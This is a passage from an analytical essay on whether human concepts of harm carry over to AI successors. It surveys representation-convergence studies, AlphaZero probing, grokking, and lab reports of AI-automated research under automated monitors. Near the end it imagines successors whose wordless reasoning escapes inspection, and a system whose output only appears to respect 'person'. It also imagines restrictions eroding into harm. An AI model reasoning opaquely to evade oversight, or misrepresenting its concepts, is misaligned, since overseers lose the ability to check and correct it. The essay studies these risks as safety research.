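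Sceptics have two answers. One is that adding datasets doesn't remove the human influence, because people chose what to measure and built the instruments according to their own theories. For example, physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly to look for the Higgs boson, which it later found. A larger collection of such data covers more of the world, but still only as people have measured it.

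Models may agree because they share human-collected data, but that is a smaller problem for restrictions on harm than for the Platonic representation hypothesis. A successor that learns only from human measurements would share the human slant on the world, and a restriction written by humans needs little more than that to carry over. The problem is more serious if the successor chooses what to measure and builds its own instruments, because it may then not share that slant.

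The other answer comes from physics, where the theories for different scales don't always turn smoothly into one another. The wave theory of light should approach the ray theory as the wavelength shrinks to zero, but there is a problem at the bright curve that a lamp makes at the bottom of a cup, where many rays bunch together. Ray theory predicts infinite brightness there, while real light produces fine fringes, and physicists need ideas from both theories to explain them. Similarly, general relativity uses a single structure to measure space and time, and this structure splits into two in the Newtonian limit. If physics is a patchwork of this kind, a system that learned from every scale at once might learn a patchwork too, and its concepts for one scale might not carry over to another.

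That is a good reason to doubt that all learners will reach one final ontology, but a weaker reason to doubt that people could translate between the learners' ontologies. Theories that don't reduce neatly to one another can still predict the same observations. For example, wave theory and ray theory predict the bright curve in the same place. The natural latents theorem requires agreement only about observations like these.

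Temperature, the standard example of a natural abstraction, applies even to the light in a hot oven, which contains no molecules whose motion could explain it. If the light and the oven walls are left together, they settle at the same temperature however anyone describes them, so temperature is more than a convenient summary of unrelated things. Entropy depends more on the observer. If two gases differ in a way that only one experimenter can detect, mixing them raises the entropy in that experimenter's calculations but not in anyone else's. A successor with better sensors could likewise make many distinctions that its parent had no use for.

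### Does the similarity survive better measurement?

Experiments can test whether the reported convergence is real, though they can't settle what reality is like. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity measures overstate how alike larger models are. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses a table for each model of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine between two models' tables after centring. Even unrelated networks score above zero, and their score rises with the number of activations per layer relative to the number of inputs.

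Deeper models are also likely to get higher similarity scores by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 32-layer models allow 1,024.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures. They repeated the whole procedure on many shuffled sets, including the search for the best layers, and found the score τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is then

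(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with τ = 0.28, and a large one scores 0.50 with τ = 0.40. The large model seems to agree more, but both have a corrected score of 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image models.

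| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Overall arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which examples are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

More capable models increasingly place the same examples near each other, but there is little evidence that their overall arrangements converge. Gröger and colleagues also found no agreement in the distances between neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap.

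Even that agreement weakens when there are more examples to choose from. With only about a thousand pictures, two models may both pick a picture of a car as the nearest neighbour of another car because there are few cars in the set. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the number of image-caption pairs from 1,024 to 15 million. The share of matching neighbours among the nearest ten fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and for the single nearest neighbour from 0.058 to 0.001. With more choice, the image model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so their choices rarely match even though both are sensible.

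Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of examples instead of a fixed number. The original experiment compared ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it measured agreement about broad categories. This explains why Gröger's group found lasting agreement among "local" neighbours while Koepke's group found that it nearly vanished.

Two models of the same type scored much higher in the larger collections, between 0.35 and 0.62. In a separate test on captions of everyday objects, six language models from different families ranked the similarities between examples of the same object almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A successor that is another language model trained on similar text may therefore preserve quite fine distinctions, while one that learns from a different kind of data may preserve only the broad ones.

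Some of the difference arises because captions leave out details that pictures contain. Longer captions improved agreement, but the improvement stopped at around 100 to 250 words, when image and language models still agreed much less closely than two image models did. So missing detail doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued in newer models, using 55 language models. Those that outperformed the strongest model in the 2024 study mostly agreed with image models less than the old trend predicted. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line predicted their agreement less accurately than guessing the newer models' average would have. It did somewhat better on two older language tests. The image models were the same throughout, so agreement might still rise if both kinds of model improved together. For now, the claim that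 a more capable successor will automatically agree more with other systems has weak support.

### Separate languages and non-human data

A comparison between languages gives better support for convergence. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used small models that had each learned from text in a single language. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English training data. They ran translated sentences through 36 pairs of models and compared the last layers using CKA. The average CKA was 0.78 for matching translations and 0.17 when they shuffled the pairs. If we count the shuffled score as zero, as Gröger's correction roughly does, the similarity is still about 0.73.

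The models agreed more when the languages were related. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Agreement also rose as training text per language grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, though some of the models trained on more text were also larger.

Zhou and colleagues then fitted a rotation between the English and German models on translated sentences and used it for a different task. While the German model was completing a sentence about a country's capital, they replaced some of its activations with rotated activations from the English model. In most cases, the German model switched to the capital that the English model was predicting for its own sentence. This suggests that the models share structure the German model can use, which we could not conclude from a similarity score alone.

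This is strong evidence against the idea that models agree only because they were trained on the same documents. Shared data could still explain the agreement in a broader sense, because German and English speakers write about many of the same things and live in similar bodies. Common human experiences such as eating, arguing and getting hurt could produce the agreement even if a system that never deals with people would have no tendency to represent things the same way.

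Models may also agree on familiar words but not on new ones. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared English-only models with models that had also learned a second language. Even when familiar English words lined up, the second language changed where English concepts left out of the alignment fell on fixed scales of meaning. The change was larger than the variation between English-only training runs. This is early evidence, since the study used one model size and a single run for each bilingual condition. But its setup resembles a developer checking a successor on familiar harms and then relying on it for unfamiliar ones.

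Researchers can vary training data more drastically with image models. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained one copy of a model design on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells, using 10 million images for each. They then tested how well each model's activations predicted human brain activity when people looked at photographs. Image type, model size and amount of training all affected the match, and the most brain-like models were the largest ones trained on the most ordinary photographs. The comparison favours the model trained on photographs, because the test used photographs too. Still, the effect of training data matters for restrictions on harm, because people write those restrictions in human concepts.

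The data furthest from everyday human life comes from chemistry. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of letters, and others take the 3D positions of its atoms. The two kinds still agreed more closely than image and language models had in earlier work. Models that were better at predicting a material's energy were also more similar to the best model. The researchers mainly used a neighbour-based measure, a type that still showed agreement after Gröger's correction.

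Wentworth's hypothesis predicts this result, since two systems with different inputs learned some of the same structure from the same matter. But training data still clearly affected what the models learned. On familiar materials, models with different architectures trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same architecture trained on different datasets. One family of models predicted the energies of small molecules well but had representations unlike those of other good models. Much of the data also came from simulations based on human approximations to quantum mechanics, so even here the models weren't learning directly from nature.

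Nearly all the models performed badly on large molecules unlike those in their training data, yet their representations became more similar overall. Edamadaka and colleagues think the models were missing the same information. Agreement between models can therefore be a sign that they share the same gaps. If a model and its successor both represented an unfamiliar danger as harmless, their similarity score would still be high.

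### Would capable systems also converge on harm?

None of these studies was designed to test representations of harm, consent or personhood. Huh and colleagues come closest when they discuss the limits of their hypothesis. They ask how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information. Consent raises the same problem, since a recording of a punch may not show whether the person who was hit had agreed to fight.

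Harm also depends on who is being harmed. Cyanide, arsenic and nerve agents have very different chemical structures and damage the body in different ways, but people group them as poisons because they can all kill people. A list of poisons for dogs would include chocolate. A model of chemistry might represent every reaction involved and still have no category for "poisonous to humans", because that category comes from our interest in staying alive. That possibility is compatible with everything Edamadaka and colleagues found.

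But human interests are part of the world too. Coins, banknotes and bank balances have no physical property in common, yet predicting what people do in shops requires the concept of money. Consent also affects what people do, including whether they call the police, go back to the same boxing gym or sue their doctor. The natural abstraction hypothesis could therefore hold for consent in any successor that learns enough about people.

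Such a successor would learn how people use the concept of consent, including where they disagree. Most people agree that a kidnapping victim hasn't consented to travel, but they disagree about whether an employee freely consents to something a boss suggests. In such cases there may be no single concept for capable systems to converge on, and accurately predicting each person's answer wouldn't determine which answer a system's restriction should follow. Personhood is harder still, as the example of chimpanzees showed. Some philosophers believe that these questions have objective answers that a good enough reasoner would discover. Similar activations in current models aren't evidence for this view, because the models learned from people who had already taken sides.

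Similarity scores also don't show what the shared representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. In a standard example, an internal state occurs when someone sees a horse, but also when they see a cow on a dark night. Knowing when the state occurs isn't enough to determine whether it means "horse", which would make the night-time cases mistakes, or "horse or cow in the dark", which would make them correct. Two models could likewise agree perfectly on a category that mixes harm with the appearance of harm, as Tsatsos's probes partly did.

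Researchers could repeat Zhou's comparison with sentences sorted by subject to test whether moral concepts are as easy to translate as physical ones, at least between systems that learn from people. If the Chinese and Arabic models agreed much less about consent than about rain or broken bones, moral concepts would seem harder to translate.

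## What happened when systems outgrew human examples or changed how they solve a task?

Most of the models whose representations agree learned from text or pictures that people made, so it is hard to tell which of their concepts would have appeared without people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, is a clearer case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Other networks changed their method of solving a task partway through training. None of these systems had a restriction on harm, but they are the nearest existing examples of a world model that grew without human guidance or reorganised itself.

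### Human chess concepts without human games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each next move and an expected result for the game. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to match what the search found and how the games ended.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network alone. They fitted probes to each of its 20 layers at many points during a million-step training run, using up to 100,000 positions from human games per probe. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores features such as threats and king safety. The researchers programmed another 116, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

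For concepts with a numerical value, they graded the probe by r²:

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that after 64,000 training steps, probes of the tenth and later layers explained more than three quarters of the variance in Stockfish's overall score of a position (r² above 0.75). Probes for many concepts did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network, so training had made the information easier to extract. AlphaZero also learned roughly the same piece values that beginners learn from books.

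This is good evidence that some human concepts come from the structure of a task, since AlphaZero had no human games to copy them from. But people had already supplied its basic ontology. The input marks the type and position of every piece, and the rules define checkmate. AlphaZero built its concepts of threats and king safety on top of those objects, and its goal of winning never had to be translated into a new ontology. A successor that learned from raw sensor readings would not be given a comparable list of persons and injuries.

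Some human concepts became harder to find as AlphaZero improved. After about 100,000 training steps, probes on the later layers predicted Stockfish's material score less accurately, and Stockfish's assessment of threats also became harder to predict. The preprint suggests that the network may use this information early and then discard it, or encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read. AlphaZero may also judge the value of a threat differently from Stockfish.

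The probe's worst predictions of Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network seems to look slightly ahead. The two programs have closely related concepts of a good position, but they differ in a particular kind of case that can't be identified from an average score of 0.75.

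McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without specifying which concepts to look for. Most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. The human concepts they used mostly describe the first half of the network's processing, and we know much less about what happens just before AlphaZero chooses a move.

### The same concepts, different choices

When the researchers repeated the probing on a second training run, the concepts developed in much the same way, but the moves sometimes differed. The table gives the probabilities that four fully trained networks assigned to Black's two main replies in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening.

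| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

The networks had the same design and training method and differed only in their random seeds. Experts now consider the two replies about equally good, so training to win should not have favoured either one, yet each network came to choose one much more often than the other.

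If this happens more widely, it matters for premise 4. A task can push every capable learner towards the concepts needed to succeed, while leaving open any choice that doesn't affect success. If following a restriction on harm makes no difference to the objective a successor is trained on, chance may determine whether the successor follows that restriction, even if the successor reliably learns the concept of harm.

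### Chess concepts that people had not used

If AlphaZero found human concepts by itself, it may also have found concepts that people don't have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to people.

They began with positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a vector v with as few non-zero entries as possible such that, at every step t,

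v · (activations on the chosen line) ≥ v · (activations on the rejected line)

If AlphaZero chose a line because it increased some concept, a vector that satisfies the inequality may represent that concept. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid a concept.

This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered twice. To check that each concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if it was new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed its vector better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

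The 97.6% figure doesn't measure how alien AlphaZero's concepts are, because many of the rejected vectors may have been noise, familiar ideas or patterns specific to one position. The novelty test compares how AlphaZero's network responds to two collections of games, so it detects ideas that are rare in human games, but people might still recognise those ideas if shown them.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each saw four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no descriptions of the concepts.

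| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2. A position counted as "solved" if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the group was small, and they say the lessons may simply have prompted players to look for stranger moves. The grandmasters had no control group, unlike the student networks, which were compared with networks trained on random positions.

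One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which invited Black to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's new position weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose. Players already knew about provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen, but they had not combined the two in this way.

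So humans could learn at least part of AlphaZero's ontology, the nearest thing we have to a superhuman one. This is encouraging for translation, but the conditions were very favourable. The pupils were among the best players in the world, they shared AlphaZero's board and rules, and a search could show them the consequences of each idea. A committee trying to understand a successor's unfamiliar concept of injury would have none of these advantages.

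### A rule that became a trade-off

Chess players learn a few rules for the opening, such as bringing the king to safety. According to the earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), AlphaZero prioritises such considerations differently. One grandmaster failed to learn a concept in which AlphaZero traded some king safety for space and active pieces. In one puzzle it advanced the pawns that sheltered its king, and in another it left the king in the centre.

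McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's measure of king safety helps predict AlphaZero's assessment of a position. The network seems to represent the concept and weigh it against other advantages, where a human player would follow the rule of keeping the king safe.

AlphaZero exposes its king when the compensation is large enough. This is an improvement in chess, because the human rule against exposing the king was only a means of winning, and AlphaZero never had that rule. But a restriction on harm is supposed to hold even when breaking it would help a system reach its goal. A successor that treated injury as AlphaZero treats an exposed king would understand injury and still cause it whenever that helped its goal enough.

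McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probing alone could not establish that AlphaZero uses any of these concepts. Schut and colleagues tested this for known strategic themes in their 2023 preprint. When they added a theme's vector to the activations, the network solved more puzzles on that theme, and the more accurate vectors helped most. For those themes, at least, the representation affects which move the network chooses.

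### When a network changes its method

AlphaZero grew gradually, but a network that learns modular addition undergoes something more like a change of world model. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Experiments often use 113 numbers instead of 12, which gives 12,769 possible sums. Researchers train the network on some of these sums and test it on the rest. At first it gets only the training sums right. Much later, it improves sharply on the others. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

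In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers had changed internally from memorising answers to treating numbers as rotations around a circle.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 8 becomes an angle of 240° and 6 becomes 180°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle:

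- 8 → (−0.50, −0.87)
- 6 → (−1, 0)

It then combines the coordinates with two trigonometric identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.50 − 0 = 0.50

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

The point (0.50, 0.87) lies at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The method works whether or not this sum was among the training examples.

With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbouring answers are only about 3 degrees apart, so a single circle separates them poorly. If each answer's score is the cosine of its angle from the computed point, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles, each with a different step size between consecutive numbers. On a circle where the step is 30 times as large, the neighbour scores about −0.10. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, so adding up the scores separates it from the others.

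Nanda and colleagues found three gradual phases behind the improvement, which looks sudden from outside. The network memorises the training sums, then builds the rotation method alongside the memorised answers, and finally removes those answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay between the second phase and the improvement to the memorised answers, which act as noise and spoil the rotation method's results on new sums.

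Here a single network changed its method but answered the training sums correctly before, during and after the change, so testing only those sums would not have revealed it. Similarly, a developer who checks a successor's restriction only on familiar requests could miss a change in how the successor decides what to refuse.

Nanda and colleagues could track the change early by measuring how far the rotation method had developed, but they designed those measurements after working out the finished algorithm. An auditor watching a successor acquire an unknown method would not know what to measure.

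The analogy is also too hopeful because addition has one correct answer for every unseen sum, so a method that generalises well does what the researchers wanted. A rule about harm may have several natural generalisations, like the rule in de Blanc's corridor, and the simplest may not be the one its writers meant. The things the task refers to also stay the same when the network's method changes, since its inputs and outputs are still the same numbers.

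### One task, several algorithms

Two networks can also learn the same task in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above "the Clock" and describes a second, "the Pizza", which networks much like Nanda's often learn instead. A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding the two angles. The table shows both methods for three sums that equal 2 on a 12-hour clock.

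| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: position of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 420°, the same as 60° | At 210°, 0.87 from the centre |
| 11 + 3 | 420°, the same as 60° | At 30°, 0.50 from the centre |
| 10 + 4 | 420°, the same as 60° | At the centre, with no direction |

The first two midpoints lie on the same straight line through the centre, on opposite sides of it, and that line identifies the answer. The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre whatever the answer is. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once. Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention can abruptly switch it from one algorithm to the other.

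Suppose an engineer builds an alarm to go off whenever the answer will be 2, by looking for an internal point at 60°. The alarm works on a Clock network. On a Pizza network it misses 8 + 6, because the midpoint is at 210°, although both networks give the same answer. The alarm can therefore stop working even if the task and the training examples stay the same.

Later work has made the two algorithms look more alike. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In a network, each circle provides something like one remainder, and together the circles identify the answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics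 of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the particular circles a network ends up with to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some circles a head start.

Whether the two networks have the same concept therefore depends on the level of detail being compared. They produce the same answer and perhaps share an abstract plan, but they differ in geometry, which an old probe or steering vector depends on. Although the task can be written in one line of algebra, researchers took about two years after observing the difference to propose a common description.

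### Vision models that moved away from the brain

AlphaZero and the addition networks had tasks with exact rules. Image recognition relies on vaguer categories, more like the ones people use to write restrictions, and the evidence about more capable image-recognition systems is mixed.

In 2014, researchers reported that networks optimised to recognise objects also predicted activity in inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain involved in object recognition. Better vision models seemed likely to be better models of the brain too. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reported that the trend had reversed, with networks becoming worse models of inferotemporal cortex as they became more accurate. A follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), makes the claim about biology in general, but it is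 weaker support than an independent replication would be.

In Raugel's 2025 experiments, by contrast, the largest networks trained on the most photographs matched human brain activity best. The two findings may be compatible, because Raugel's group varied the size and training of one design, while the 2023 result concerns successive networks that engineers improved for accuracy. More training may make a given design match the brain better, even as newer, more accurate designs match it less well.

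If the 2023 finding holds, it is evidence against the idea that capable systems must come to resemble humans internally. But a poor match with the brain doesn't imply that a network ends up with a different concept. A network could recognise dogs from patterns of fur that a monkey's brain largely ignores and still label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly. It might mislabel only unusual cases, such as a dog with no fur. Someone who relied on a successor's concept of "person" would worry about similarly unusual cases.

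### Easier to understand, then harder?

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has proposed a pattern that would connect several of these results. In Evan Hubinger's account of it, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisper and more familiar. Beyond human ability, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

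The original evidence was thin. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* mentions that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. Both are far below human ability in general, so they are evidence only about the part of the curve where interpretability rises with capability. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan found the comparison unconvincing even for that part, because nobody knew how the networks built their apparently human concepts. He also noted that a system can use simple concepts that are very hard for an outsider to find. For example, people easily understand their own concepts, but neuroscientists can't identify them from a brain's wiring.

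Filan added that, as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs that play it best. Schut and colleagues have since come close to doing this in chess. Their result also fits a guess that Olah, commenting on evhub's post, called wild speculation. He expected AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program, to have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He took the falling part of the curve to mean that useful abstractions take more and more work to learn.

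AlphaZero's training history partly fits the curve too. Human concepts became much more readable early on, and a few became less readable as the program grew stronger. But Stockfish's measure of threats is only one formula for a human idea, and a drop in a linear probe's score may mean that the network encodes the idea differently. The unexplained patterns in the later layers could be alien concepts, or ordinary ones that nobody has identified yet. Grokking resembles the rising part of the curve, since the network replaced memorised answers with a tidy algorithm, but the network gained no capacity. Testing the curve would require following a single measure of intelligibility from weak systems to superhuman ones, and none of these studies did that.

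Hubinger suspects that the curve falls at the end only because the overseer is an unaided human. With help from AI assistants, people might continue to understand more capable systems. They would then have to trust the assistants' account of a concept they couldn't check themselves, much as the SmartVault's owners have to trust its reporter.

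## How far do the results reach towards a successor designed by AI?

People chose AlphaZero's objective, designed its network, and built every successor in the transfer experiments. Most of these successors started from their parent's weights, and the rest learned from similar text. In Tsatsos's tests, parent and successor also split each prompt into the same tokens, so both received the same input. A successor designed by an AI might not start from its parent's weights, learn from similar text, or split prompts into the same tokens.

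### Where the tests stop

| Successor | Closest evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Old probes nearly always worked in Duan's tests | Large models |
| Fine-tune | New probes worked, but old ones often failed | Long reinforcement learning |
| Distillation into the same base | Old probes worked on all four of Tsatsos's distilled models | Other recipes, and whether refusals survive |
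| New training run on similar data | Anchored probes kept about 85% of their advantage between six chat models, and much less on some others | What makes a model an exception |
| Other architecture | Mixed results on one mixture-of-experts transformer | Language models that aren't transformers |
| Other data or objective | Human concepts in AlphaZero, and shared structure in models of molecules | Concepts of harm or consent |
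| System designed by an AI | None | Everything |

The rows further down the table have fewer tests, and those tests have less to do with harm. There is also a gap in capability, because none of these studies ran harm probes on a model with more than 32 billion weights.

### What eight successes can establish

Tsatsos's old probes kept working on all eight successors. If these were eight independent trials, each with the same chance p of failure, the chance of eight successes would be (1 − p)⁸, which drops to 5% when p is 31%. Eight successes out of eight would therefore still allow a failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence.

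| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The real trials weren't independent, since two successors came from each base model and all the distilled models came from one recipe. If they count as only four independent trials, the limit rises to 53%.

Even 299 successes would set a limit on the failure rate only for successors drawn from the same population, here fairly small transformers that people trained further from existing base models. That limit wouldn't apply to a system that an AI designed from scratch.

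The present results do little to show whether concepts such as harm persist in any capable system or only while parent and successor share data and lineage, meaning descent from the same weights. Both hypotheses predict that transfer will usually work between current models. According to two 2024 studies that Tsatsos cites, fine-tuning mostly keeps a base model's existing computations and adds to them, so shared lineage would explain much of this transfer.

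Suppose someone gives the two hypotheses even odds. They think a successful transfer between current models is 95% likely if concepts persist everywhere and 90% likely if persistence depends on shared data and lineage. After seeing a success, their probability for "everywhere" becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925 = 51%

The table compares this with a test on a model trained on different data. All the likelihoods are invented.

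| Test | Success likely if "everywhere" | Success likely if "while shared" | "Everywhere" after a success | "Everywhere" after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another current model | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| A model with different data | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |

About 20 independent successes on current models would shift the odds as far as one success on the model with different data. The result depends heavily on the 30%, though. Someone who thinks concepts would survive a change of data 80% of the time even under the second hypothesis would move only to 53%.

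### How much of the building AI does now

OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

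In September, Anthropic published figures on AI's role in its own research and development, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, an AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It didn't reach AL5 in any area the company measured. Anthropic acknowledges that these measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

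Supervision at this scale can be mostly automated. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents worked at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out, and another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 a week reached a person.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a newer assessment on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with great uncertainty. The estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams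 Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models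 was low. It also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These reports all describe AI speeding up work that people direct. None describes an AI that chose its successor's training data, objective and architecture by itself. Almost all the information comes from what companies decide to release, a weakness that CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out.

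A successor designed by an AI wouldn't necessarily be radically different from its predecessor. If a company asks an AI to improve a chatbot, the AI may train another transformer on the same web pages, and the result would belong in the fourth row of the map. A robot controller that a human team trains entirely in simulation would belong in a lower row. The risk to a restriction depends on what the designer changes, though an AI that can try thousands of designs may reach unfamiliar ones sooner.

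### Which changes in design would matter?

Suppose an AI's task is to improve a system that runs a warehouse. It finds that human text makes up most of the training cost but barely increases the number of parcels the system moves per hour, so it replaces the text with simulated warehouses. Without aiming to remove a restriction on harm, the AI has removed most of the examples from which the system could learn what harm is.

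A change of objective could do similar damage even with the text still there. A model that predicts human writing has to distinguish an accident from an assault, but a system rewarded for moving parcels needs only the distinctions that affect parcels. It has to steer around both people and pallets, and one variable for "obstacle" would be enough for that. If its developers translated "never injure a person" into "never hit an obstacle", the new rule would prevent collisions but would not stop the system from locking someone in a cold store.

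The objective also affects whether training favours compliance. If the system delivers fewer parcels when it stops for people, training will work against the restriction, however clearly the system represents a person. There is a serious gap in the evidence about long training of this kind, because the reinforcement-learning models that Tsatsos examined had barely changed from the models they were trained from.

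A new architecture seems less likely to remove the concept if the data and objective stay the same. Among the chemistry models, those that shared a dataset were more similar on familiar materials than those that shared an architecture. But the tools people use to check for the concept might not work on a new architecture. A probe reads a fixed list of activations at a fixed layer, and a system that keeps rewriting its own weights, or stores most of its knowledge in an external memory, may have no such list. Its developers might then be unable to tell whether it still had the concept.

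Internal reasoning that doesn't use words could affect both the concept and the tools. Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps, so they regularly have to put their working into human vocabulary. A designer might find it more efficient to feed a model's activations straight into its next step of reasoning. The model could then go through hundreds of steps without using a human category, and nobody could read the steps to see where "person" had dropped out. It might still put its conclusions into words at the end, translating a category like "obstacle" as "person" often enough to look right.

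### Could someone just teach the restriction again?

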